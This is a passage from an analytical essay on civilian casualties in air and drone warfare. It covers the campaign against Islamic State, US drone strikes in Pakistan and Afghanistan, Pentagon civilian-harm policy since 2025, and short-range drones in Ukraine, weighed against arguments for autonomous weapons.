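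Checkpoint deaths are the best real example of what Arkin hoped robots could prevent, but that hope applies to only a limited share of the civilian deaths. In the short events, bombing killed more than twice as many civilians as Coalition gunfire did, and bomber crews' fear for their own lives explains few of those deaths. Some of the bombing protected frightened soldiers on the ground, but the crews' difficulty was that they could not see who was in the building.

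### The air war on Islamic State

The American-led coalition that formed in 2014 used aircraft ranging from B-52 bombers, designed in the 1950s, to remotely piloted drones, and its totals for strikes and civilian deaths do not separate them. President Obama called the campaign the most precise air campaign in history. By November 2017 the coalition had acknowledged killing 466 civilians in Iraq. Democracy Now! (2017) reported that, by the official count, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157.

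For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq soon after Islamic State had lost control of them, and in three areas they tried to find every strike. They went from house to house, checked satellite images for destroyed buildings they had missed, and left out houses that neighbours had demolished in revenge. They found 103 air strikes, of which one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the pair, adds that those strikes killed 75 civilians and that the coalition had acknowledged none of them.

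Airwars, a British group, collects local reports of civilian deaths and grades them. Its *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* lists between 19,233 and 29,841 alleged deaths. Airwars classes 8,264 to 13,360 of these as confirmed by the coalition or fairly reported. It sets aside thousands more, mainly as "contested", because reports conflict about who was responsible. The coalition's own count has risen to 1,475 deaths in 368 incidents. Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* gives roughly 1,400 for 2014 to 2019, so nearly all of the deaths in the coalition's count occurred during the main war.

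The table splits these figures into the terms that make up harm per attack. For Iraq and Syria together, it divides by Airwars' count of 34,790 strikes and treats each incident as one strike.

| Source | Strikes | Share that killed civilians | Deaths in each of those | Harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, Iraq to late 2017 | about 14,000 | 0.6% | 5 | 0.03 |
| Khan and Gopal, three areas of Iraq | 103 | 20% | 4 | 0.7 |
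| Coalition, Iraq and Syria | 34,790 | 1.1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| Airwars, Iraq and Syria | 34,790 | 4.5% | 5–9 | 0.24–0.38 |

All four rows show roughly the same number of civilians killed per deadly strike, but they differ enormously in how often a strike killed anyone. The coalition's count therefore fell short mostly because it left out whole incidents that the coalition never recorded or did not believe.

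The figure of 31 times is uncertain. Khan and Gopal surveyed inhabited areas, while the official rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes on open country, so the true national rate was probably below one in five. The Iraqi air force may have carried out some of the strikes, and only 21 of the 75 deaths came from strikes within 50 metres of a location in the coalition's logs. The sample is also small. If the 103 strikes were a random draw, the real rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 28 per cent, though the lower end would still be some 20 times the official rate. Other features of the sample would have lowered the count. It excluded western Mosul, where the fighting was worst, and missed the families of Islamic State members, who had fled or were in camps. It also covered a region where the coalition had unusually good informants.

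### Why the official counts missed so many

Khan later obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths and published the results in The New York Times in December 2021 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*). The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Across all 1,311 cases, its investigators visited a strike site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors a total of two times.

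To assess reports of civilian deaths, the US military relied on aerial video that was often only seconds or minutes long. In January 2017, a strike on a house in the Zerai district of Mosul killed 16 civilians. The military watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. It reversed that decision in September 2020, after the journalist Azmat Khan had pursued the case for years. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed house for fear of a second strike, so a short video was likely to end before anyone carried out a body. The strike logs were also unreliable. An air force captain assured Khan and her fellow journalist Anand Gopal that the coalition could account for every weapon, but when they submitted their own coordinates, they found that it could not always do so.

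A more basic flaw is that if analysts mistake a family for fighters, the video afterwards appears to show dead fighters, so the civilian deaths can go unnoticed. Misidentification appeared in only 4 per cent of the military's cases, but in 17 per cent of the incidents Khan checked on the ground, where it accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. In July 2016 American special forces bombed what they took for three staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported 85 fighters killed. According to Khan's investigation, more than 120 villagers died there, in houses where they had gathered at night for safety. The military conceded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died "intermixed with the fighters".

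Countries also used different standards of proof. The coalition accepted that a strike had killed a civilian if this was more likely than not. Airwars believes that Britain demanded something close to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". Britain denies that any civilian died in three of its own strikes where the coalition accepts that some did.

In more than half of the credible cases of civilian harm, somebody walked or drove into the target area after the crew had fired, as the train at Grdelica did, but these cases accounted for only a tenth of the acknowledged casualties. The heavy losses came from strikes on buildings where nobody had seen the people inside, and from explosives stored at the target. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory at Hawija, north of Baghdad. American planners had reworked their calculations until the model predicted no civilian deaths,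 the only result the Dutch would accept. The factory blew up and killed as many as 70 people, many of them from displaced families sheltering nearby.

Planning protected civilians less than it had in 2003. In Khan's sample, misidentification was as common in strikes planned long in advance as in hurried ones. Planned targets in 2003 were mostly state buildings that everyone could identify, while Islamic State used ordinary houses, and a month of drone footage may not be enough to tell a headquarters from a home where women seldom go out. Lawrence Lewis, who had advised the Pentagon on civilian deaths, told Khan that the military did not use its precise weapons to "buy down risk for civilians" but to make attacks it could not have made before. Levy had drawn the same conclusion from Israel's air campaigns in Gaza. Lewis's remark is an insider's judgement, and the documents cannot show which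 strikes commanders would have cancelled if they had had only cruder bombs.

### Mosul, and who fought on the ground

Iraqi forces retook Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017. Iraqi soldiers and police fought through the streets, Kurdish Peshmerga and Shia militias took part around the city, and a small number of Americans stayed close behind to direct air support. In December 2016 the Obama administration let commanders nearer the front call in strikes. Gopal told Airwars that civilian deaths in eastern Mosul rose sharply within about two weeks, before the fighting reached the denser western half. He and Khan did not publish a rate, so this remains the impression of two careful observers. If he is right, the looser rules reduced risk mainly for Iraqi infantry and increased it for civilians.

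On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in the Mosul al-Jadida district to kill two snipers. The military later acknowledged that at least 103 civilians had died, the largest toll it admitted in the war. Early press reports had put the number above 270, according to *Civilian casualties grow in Iraq and Syria* (2017), an article on the website of the congressman Ted Lieu. By the end of the war, much of Mosul and of Raqqa, Islamic State's Syrian capital, was rubble, according to Common Dreams. The mainly Kurdish Syrian Democratic Forces did the ground fighting in Raqqa. The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) reports that Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than ten times as many civilian deaths there as the Americans did.

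The campaign against Islamic State was close to the pattern Shaw described, with local allies fighting in the streets and Western aircraft overhead. But many civilians would have died however the coalition fought. Islamic State forced families to move with it as it retreated, and American infantry had wrecked much of Fallujah in 2004 even while risking their own lives.

Several Shia militias sent in all their troops and failed to take Bashir, a small town south of Kirkuk. The Peshmerga then attacked with far fewer men and with coalition air support, and the town fell within hours. When Khan visited the next day, many parts of it were still smoking. The air support almost certainly saved the lives of allied fighters, but it left the town in ruins.

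Leaving the Iraqis to use their own aircraft and artillery might have been worse. Ceasefire's *Civilian deaths in the anti-ISIS bombing campaigns 2014* (2015) attributes over 2,800 of more than 4,000 civilian deaths in the first phase of the war to bombardment by Iraqi forces. In Khan's sample, about one strike in five had killed civilians, whether she counted every strike or only those she could identify as the coalition's, so it did not show the similar gap she had expected between the Iraqi air force and the coalition.

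## The record from American drone campaigns

In 2002 an American Predator drone killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, far from any battlefield where American troops were fighting. Over the next two decades the United States carried out hundreds more strikes in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia, most of them with remotely piloted drones. In Afghanistan, drones and crewed aircraft flew in the same war. If safety made the operators more patient, as Arkin hopes it will make robots, the effect should appear in the casualty records. People chose all the targets, so none of this evidence is about autonomous weapons.

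The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, kept a database of the strikes. According to the think tank Brookings, the Bureau recorded 10,000 to 17,000 people killed in the four countries from 2002 to 2020, of whom 800 to 1,750 were thought to be civilians.

### The official count and its rivals

The Obama administration published its own total for strikes outside active war zones on 1 July 2016. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* reported that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The summary excluded war zones, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and did not list the countries it covered or break the figures down by year. It acknowledged that independent estimates of non-combatant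 deaths for the same period ranged from just over 200 to just over 900.

Most of those estimates come from the Bureau and two American organisations, the think tank New America and the Long War Journal, a news site that follows jihadist groups. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations averaged the three groups' figures and got totals of about 578 strikes, 4,189 militants killed and 474 civilians killed (Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*). These totals also cover the first half of 2016 and 50 strikes under President Bush, so they should be somewhat higher than the official ones.

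The independent counts are most detailed for Pakistan, and *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek 2016) compares them. The table uses its figures, with New America's minimum estimates, and shows the independent range for 2009–15 divided by the official number of strikes.

| Count | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, outside war zones, 2009–15 | 473 | 64–116 | 0.14–0.25 |
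| Independent estimates, same period | 473 | about 200–900 | 0.4–1.9 |
| Zenko's average of three groups, to July 2016 | 578 | 474 | 0.8 |
| Bureau, Pakistan, 2004–13 | 383 | 416–951 | 1.1–2.5 |
| New America, Pakistan, 2004–13, identified civilians | 370 | 258 | 0.7 |
| New America, Pakistan, with the unidentified dead added | 370 | 456 | 1.2 |

Part of the gap comes from the two sides' different sources. The government has video, intercepted calls and informants. It argued that these let it recognise fighters whom outsiders had mistaken for civilians, and that terrorist groups planted false stories in the local press. The independent groups rely mainly on news reports, although the Bureau also used leaked documents, court papers and some field research. Few journalists could enter Pakistan's tribal areas, where most of the strikes took place, and Columbia Law School concluded that estimates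 based on media reports might significantly undercount civilian deaths.

The U.S. government's advantage is smaller than it looks because it usually checked the results of strikes from the air, a method that missed many dead civilians in Iraq. The Pakistani government told a UN investigator that it had confirmed at least 400 civilian deaths and thought another 200 probable. Lewis and Vavrichek consider 400 to 600 a reasonable range for Pakistan, though possibly too low.

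The counts also differ in how they treat the dead whom nobody could identify, many of them men of fighting age. New America sorts the dead into civilians, militants and "unknown". Lewis added the 198 unknowns to the civilians, because the law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. This raised New America's civilian total by about three-quarters and the number of strikes that had killed civilians from 32 to 75. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* objects that people counting the dead afterwards need not apply a presumption meant for those who fire. It is very unlikely that all 198 were civilians, but Lewis also used the lowest estimate for each strike, which lowers the total.

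In 2012 The New York Times reported that the administration counted every man of fighting age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. The White House eventually denied this, and the 2016 summary repeated the denial. The administration also said its non-combatant figure included people it lacked the evidence to call combatants. Leaked documents suggest that earlier practice was different. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the classified assessments of 114 strikes that NBC News obtained in 2013 described about a quarter of the dead only as "other militants" and acknowledged a single civilian casualty.

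The official count probably includes strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones, as Zenko presumed, and perhaps missiles fired from ships. A cruise missile killed 41 civilians in Yemen in 2009, according to a Human Rights Watch figure that Just Security cites. If the government accepted that figure and included the strike, this one missile accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the non-combatant deaths the government admitted. Including such strikes can only have raised the official death toll, so it does not explain why the toll is so low, but it means nobody can calculate from the official figures how many civilians drones killed.

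### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

A better comparison is between drones and crewed aircraft in the same war. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser whom Khan quoted on Iraq, made that comparison for the US military, using air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The military released only a summary of his study, which the blog Geographical Imaginations quotes. He found that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude" more likely than crewed ones to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but the number of casualties per incident was about the same.

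An engagement is an attack, whatever its result. An incident is an engagement that killed or injured at least one civilian. Suppose, with invented figures, that crewed aircraft make 1,000 attacks and drones make 100. If 1 per cent of the crewed attacks and 10 per cent of the drone attacks harm civilians, each kind of aircraft causes ten incidents. With four casualties per incident, each causes 40 casualties, but a drone attack is ten times as likely to harm civilians. Lewis's finding is therefore about how often attacks harmed civilians, since the number of casualties per incident was about the same for both kinds of aircraft.

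Many newspapers instead reported that drones had killed ten times as many civilians as crewed aircraft. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, pointed out that the finding concerned the likelihood of casualties, which include injured people. Drones accounted for only 5 to 6 per cent of weapon releases in Afghanistan at the time. If each release counts as one attack, drones would have caused somewhat more than a third of the casualties, even at ten times the crewed rate.

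The finding is hard to evaluate because the data and method remain classified. Outsiders do not know how many attacks Lewis studied or whether drones and crewed aircraft flew similar missions. For example, crewed aircraft may more often have supported soldiers who could see the enemy, while drones hunted people without troops nearby. The year he studied also followed General Stanley McChrystal's restrictions on air strikes, so crews may have been unusually careful.

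The two categories also overlap, because drones often found the targets that crewed aircraft attacked. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator crew watched two vehicles and decided they were carrying Taliban fighters towards an American special forces unit. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was hostile too. A helicopter then fired on all three and killed or wounded dozens of civilians. If analysts sort attacks by the aircraft that fired, this one counts against crewed aircraft, even though the drone crew made the mistake.

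Lewis suggested that the cause was limited training, which had little to do with the aircraft. In an article with Sarah Holewinski, who ran the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict, he wrote that drone operators and video analysts had received little instruction in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken crews away from missions when commanders wanted more flights. The released summary also recommended training aimed at the causes Lewis had found, though it did not list them. If he is right, the extra danger to Afghan civilians came from the pressure to fly more missions, and the operators' personal safety neither caused nor prevented it.

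### The thirty-times estimate

Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, gave a larger figure, estimating that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft. For drones, they averaged figures from the Bureau, New America and the Long War Journal for strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. For crewed aircraft, they used UN casualty counts for Afghanistan and the average of the Pentagon's and Airwars' counts for the bombing of Islamic State.

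Just Security found several problems with Zenko and Wolf's comparison of drones and crewed aircraft. They counted individual bombs and missiles for the crewed campaigns but whole strikes for the drone campaigns, and one strike often involves several missiles. If the average air strike in Iraq released three bombs, this difference in counting alone would make crewed aircraft look three times as safe as they were.

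Zenko and Wolf also used the Pentagon's very low count on only one side of their comparison. In 2016 the Pentagon acknowledged 55 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars listed 1,595. The average is 825, about half the Airwars figure. They also compared more than seven years of drone strikes with less than two years of bombing, although most of the civilian deaths from drones under Obama had happened in the early years.

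Just Security's contributors got the reverse result when they compared strikes with strikes for 2014 to 2016 and left out the Pentagon's count. The casualty rate per strike was 33 per cent higher in Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft did most of the bombing. The contributors also noted that crewed aircraft had recently caused most of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, although drones flew most of the missions. Lewis's finding for 2010–11 would suggest the opposite, but many drone missions involve no shooting.

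The Bureau's counts also lead to different conclusions for different years. Its minimum for Pakistan up to 2013, 1.1 civilian deaths per strike, is three to five times the rate Airwars found for the mostly crewed war on Islamic State. For the 42 strikes in Pakistan after May 2013, the Bureau counted at most six civilian deaths, according to the archive that Airwars now hosts. That is at most 0.14 per strike, below the Airwars rate.

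Neither result separates the effect of the aircraft from the effect of the setting. Bombers in Iraq and Syria were often supporting an assault on a crowded city, while drones in Pakistan mostly attacked houses and vehicles in rural districts after long surveillance. Comparing the same years and using the same unit removes the worst errors, but it doesn't correct for this difference. The estimate of thirty times is almost certainly far too high, and the evidence is too weak to show whether drones were better or worse than crewed aircraft on the same job. Lewis's comparison has the best design, but it is the only one that nobody outside the government can check.

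### When the missile hits and the intelligence is wrong

Zenko and Wolf suspected that most of the harm came from misidentification. The best-known misidentification happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport. Drone operators followed a car for about eight hours, concluded that the driver was preparing another bombing, and fired after he parked in a courtyard among houses.

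The missile hit the car and killed the driver and nine other Afghans, seven of them children. The driver worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had been loading held water. The military first said it had stopped an attack. It admitted the mistake in mid-September, a week after The New York Times published evidence that there was no bomb. According to *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), no American official was held accountable.

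This strike had nearly everything that ought to make drones safer for civilians, including hours of video, an accurate missile and a crew in no danger. But the crew was trying to protect soldiers in danger at the airport and believed that waiting might get them killed. By mid-2013, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Obama had in effect conceded that the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan also served partly to protect American troops across the border in Afghanistan. To that extent, those strikes moved danger from soldiers in Afghanistan to villagers in Pakistan.

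Long surveillance can also mislead. Geographical Imaginations argues that drone operators feel close to the battle, rather than numbed by distance as Arkin worried. Operators described themselves as eighteen inches from the battle, the distance from the eye to the screen. On this account, they identify so strongly with the troops they support that they tend to see any Afghan near those troops as a threat. Sharper pictures would not correct that, because the crew already sees the people clearly but misunderstands what they are doing. Lewis's review of cases in Afghanistan found that American forces had killed farmers because digging a drainage ditch looked like planting a bomb.

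In Pakistan, operators sometimes attacked people without trying to identify them, because their behaviour matched a pattern, such as young men doing jumping jacks at a suspected training camp. Officials called these attacks signature strikes. They were the closest any of these campaigns came to using an autonomous weapon, which also attacks whatever matches a stored description. However, a person still judged each match and could in principle notice that something was odd. Critics blamed signature strikes for many civilian deaths, but none of the counts separates those deaths from deaths in strikes on named people.

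### Why the toll fell in Pakistan

Civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan fell steeply over the campaign. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, about two-thirds of the few strikes before 2008 killed civilians, compared with about one-third in 2008–09 and about one in seven from 2010 to 2013. Using the midpoints of the Bureau's estimates, Raman and colleagues attributed about 607 civilian deaths to the 263 strikes before July 2011, or 2.3 per strike. The 61 strikes after May 2013 killed about seven civilians, or 0.1 per strike.

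The operators were as safe in 2006 as in 2013, so their safety cannot explain a twentyfold fall. It also did not prevent the heavy toll of the early years.

Raman and colleagues credit a rule that Obama announced in May 2013. It allowed the United States to strike outside declared war zones only if it had "near certainty" that it had the right target and that no civilians would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed for some civilian deaths. Under the new rule, officials wanted a positive identification instead of suspicious behaviour, and lawyers and commanders examined predicted civilian harm more closely.

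The preprint by Raman and colleagues uses a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the months before a rule took effect and another to the months after, and treats a sudden gap between the two as the rule's effect. The method works if nothing else changed abruptly at the same time. Officials told the researchers that they had begun applying the stricter standard well before Obama's speech, so the researchers put the start in July 2011. They estimated that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. A simulation estimated that it saved 320 lives in total.

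The choice of date is the weak point, because it rested partly on interviews and partly on a statistical search for the month in which the trend in deaths broke. A test for a sudden drop is more likely to find one if the researcher has first searched for the date where the drop is largest. The estimates are also fragile. With a window of four years on each side of July 2011 and the most cautious version of the test, chance alone would produce a fall in monthly deaths at least as large as the one found about one time in seven, and a fall in deaths per strike at least as large nearly one time in four.

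Much of the improvement also came before the rule supposedly took hold. The share of strikes that killed civilians had already dropped from about two-thirds to one in seven by 2010. Better surveillance and more experience could explain that. By 2011 the United States had also killed many of the most dangerous leaders, and commanders could wait for a clear shot at less important ones. Raman and colleagues reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed jumped in July 2011. That makes a sudden change in targets less likely, but a gradual change would not have produced a jump. The rule probably helped bring civilian deaths close to zero, but something else seems to have caused most of the earlier decline.

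It is also disputed whether the restraint put soldiers at greater risk. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who co-wrote the preprint, argued in an article for a West Point institute that "no such trade-off exists" between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians in counterterrorism drone strikes (Lushenko). The preprint is more cautious about declared war zones, where troops under fire call on drones for help and a stricter rule could get some of them killed. In Pakistan no American infantry were near the targets, so a crew could let a suspect drive away without endangering anyone in the area. That supports Arkin's claim that a weapon with no one to protect can wait, provided that someone orders it to.

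People under the drones could feel unsafe even when fewer of them died, and none of the counts above includes this harm. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes research that used mobile phone data from Yemen and found that American drone strikes drove many civilians from their homes and set off bursts of calls, even when the strikes killed no civilians.

### American reporting and harm-reduction rules since 2025

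The 2016 total was meant to be the first in a yearly series that included strikes outside war zones, but President Trump revoked the reporting requirement in 2019. A separate law still requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. That report covers only military operations, so it omits strikes by the CIA, which ran the campaign in Pakistan.

After the Kabul strike and Khan's investigations, the Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 with 133 actions for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. Congress required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a 2023 instruction set common procedures for assessing reports of civilian deaths. ProPublica reported that about 200 people worked on the programme.

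The Pentagon began dismantling its work on preventing civilian harm within weeks of Pete Hegseth's arrival as defence secretary. Staff learned in March 2025 that their offices would close (Ismay and Khan, in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). The centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and started developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had lowered the level of command needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people its forces may target.

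The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives. Slow hiring and poor oversight had delayed the work before 2025, but seven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. After officials proposed major changes, commands stopped funding the database, which had been due to start in October 2025, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy rejected the inspector general's recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law.

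The 2023 instruction and the annual report both formally remain. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243. For 2024 it had acknowledged two deaths, according to Singh and Ali (2026). All 153 died in three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025, on the capital Sanaa (5 deaths), the port of Ras Isa (80) and the northern city of Saada (68), where a strike hit a migrant detention centre. The Pentagon did not name the type of aircraft, so these deaths are not evidence for or against drones. Its investigators visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses, and they were still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

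It is unclear whether the cuts caused the rise from 2 deaths to 153. The United States bombed Yemen far more heavily in 2025, and more attacks would have killed more people even under the old rules. The three strikes also took place within weeks of the announcement that the offices would close, when some of the staff may still have been at work. The cuts will probably do more damage to the record itself, because fewer people are now looking for mistakes.

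The US military acknowledged that an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent in new information, investigators re-examined the video with new methods and interviewed more people. In 2025 the military accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

Civilian casualty counts still depend on who is defined as a civilian, as they did in Pakistan. The Pentagon's 2025 total leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). The Pentagon calls the targets of those strikes "narco-terrorists" and found no civilian casualties in the region. It also claimed a strong record of complying with the law of war, which Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026)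 disputes.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth consulted the military's top commanders before making the cuts. By August 2026, the reaction to civilian deaths was strong enough that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

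## Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and the first wars with AI targeting

In wars from Kosovo to Yemen, people chose nearly every target. In the wars of the 2020s, software has taken over parts of that work. It is hard to find out which parts, because armies keep the details secret and manufacturers have an interest in making their products sound advanced.

| War | What software did | Who chose the targets | Evidence |
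|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, most short-range drones | Little beyond keeping the aircraft stable | The operator, on live video | UN investigators' interviews and videos the units published |
| Ukraine, self-steering drones | Followed a marked target over the last stretch | The operator, before the link failed | Interviews with soldiers and manufacturers |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Listed people and buildings as possible targets | Officers, reportedly in seconds for some targets | Anonymous Israeli officers, whom the army contradicts |
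| Iran, 2026 | Sorted intelligence for planners | American officers | The American military's own statements |
| Sudan | Unclear | Probably operators and planners | UN counts of the dead, which do not cover how the drones worked |
| Libya 2020, and one test in Ukraine in 2024 | Allegedly found and attacked targets alone | Nobody, if the claims are true | One UN panel and one drone maker |

### Short-range drones and the civilians of Kherson

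Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the end of October 2026, UN monitors had verified almost 18,000 civilian deaths there, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). The true number is certainly higher, because the monitors count only deaths they can verify and have little access to the territory Russia occupies.

A growing share of the victims die from short-range drones, mostly small quadcopters that carry explosives up to a few tens of kilometres. The operator of the common FPV (first-person-view) type watches the drone's camera feed through goggles. A person pilots these drones remotely and normally watches the target until shortly before impact. The figures below are all UN monitors' counts. The yearly totals come from *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026), the half-year total from Dengi.ua's *Drone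 and Missile Attacks* (2026), the July figures from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026), and the October figures from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 19 |
| 2025 | 580 | 3,295 | 48 |
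| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 70 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 111 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 |

July was the worst month of the war for civilian harm from short-range drones, but heavier weapons still kill more civilians. In October, missiles and long-range drones killed 177 civilians, and glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, killed 92. On 2 November, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in the south-east, where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, more than the monitors attributed to short-range drones in all of October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

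These drones look safe for civilians when measured by harm per attack. President Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. If only a tenth of them were armed and reached the front, and they killed about 200 civilians that year, one civilian died for every 750 drones. The rate is low because most of the drones attack soldiers and many miss, and it can be low even when some attacks kill civilians deliberately.

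The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a separate body from the monitors, found such killing in Kherson, a southern province that the river Dnipro divides between the two armies. It concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone units had been murdering civilians on the Ukrainian-held right bank since July 2024, and that the attacks were a crime against humanity. According to the Kyiv Independent, the commission interviewed 91 people, including victims, witnesses and officials, and examined upwards of 300 videos and 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram. The United Nations in Ukraine's *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025) reports that by September the commission had found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river. Operators followed people, sometimes over long distances, and dropped explosives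 on them. They also hit ambulances. Telegram channels close to the units posted videos of the attacks with threats telling residents to leave, and thousands did. In October 2025 the commission added a finding of forcible transfer, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025).

The commission could not finish investigating Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones do the same, because it had no access to the territory and Russia did not answer its questions. *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (UN News, 2025) reports that 89 per cent of the civilian casualties from short-range drones up to April 2025 occurred in territory that Ukraine controlled. The monitors' poor access to Russian-controlled territory may explain part of that share.

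Kherson is evidence against the general claim that a safe operator with a good view will spare civilians. The Russian operators sat across a wide river from people who could not hurt them. They had live video and time to look, the conditions that Arkin hoped would make robots patient, and they used both to hunt them. Arkin's argument applies only to an army that wants to obey the law, and an army that sends operators to chase pensioners would be unlikely to program its robots to spare them.

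In October 2026 the two sides observed a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, on the Russian-held bank. Civilian casualties in Kherson province that month fell to 6 killed and 105 injured. In July, all weapons together had killed 34 people and injured 424 in Kherson city alone. During the ceasefire, monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the province. Drone operators could stop when ordered to, but mines, the oldest autonomous weapons, stayed armed, and people continued to die or lose limbs to them.

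### A war that exposes both armies

Shaw's theory describes armies that lose hardly any soldiers. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that up to 325,000 Russian soldiers and between 100,000 and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died by the end of 2025. The UN had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths by then. On these figures, Russia had lost roughly twenty soldiers for every civilian killed, whereas in Shaw's wars the West killed at least ten civilians for every soldier it lost. Even if the true civilian toll were three times the verified one, Russia would have lost about seven soldiers for every civilian killed.

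Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told The New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides in Ukraine. Drone operators are also killed, since they usually work within range of the enemy's drones. Russia's Rubikon drone unit, formed in 2024, specialises partly in hunting Ukrainian crews. American operators who flew drones over Pakistan from Nevada faced no comparable danger.

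Ukraine wants to keep its soldiers out of reach, mainly because Russia has many more. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes replacing soldiers in direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central goal. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely. One captured Russian said he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered.

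Russia's conduct suggests that governments can put foreign civilians in great danger even when they are not especially worried about losing soldiers. Russia has accepted enormous losses and has found other people to bear some of them. In October 2026 the UN commission concluded that Russia had recruited men trafficked from several countries into its army (United Nations in Ukraine, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*, 2026). This resembles the use of local allies in Shaw's account, because in both cases the state sends men whose deaths matter less to its voters.

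Civilians on both sides of the war in Ukraine are in danger because each side can strike the other's territory. Russia reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured on its own territory in the first half of 2026, more than double the casualties of a year earlier, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The monitors cannot check most of those claims. They verified 1,396 civilian deaths in Ukraine over the same period, so on these figures the danger is greater in Ukraine.

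Drones have widened the dangerous area near the front, while soldiers remain at risk. A road twenty kilometres behind the trenches used to be fairly safe from everything except heavy artillery and aircraft. Now a drone operator can target a single car on it. Villagers have to drive along that road to evacuate, so people who stay because they are old or poor face a risk every time they go out, and a large one if they finally leave.

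### Drones that steer themselves at the end

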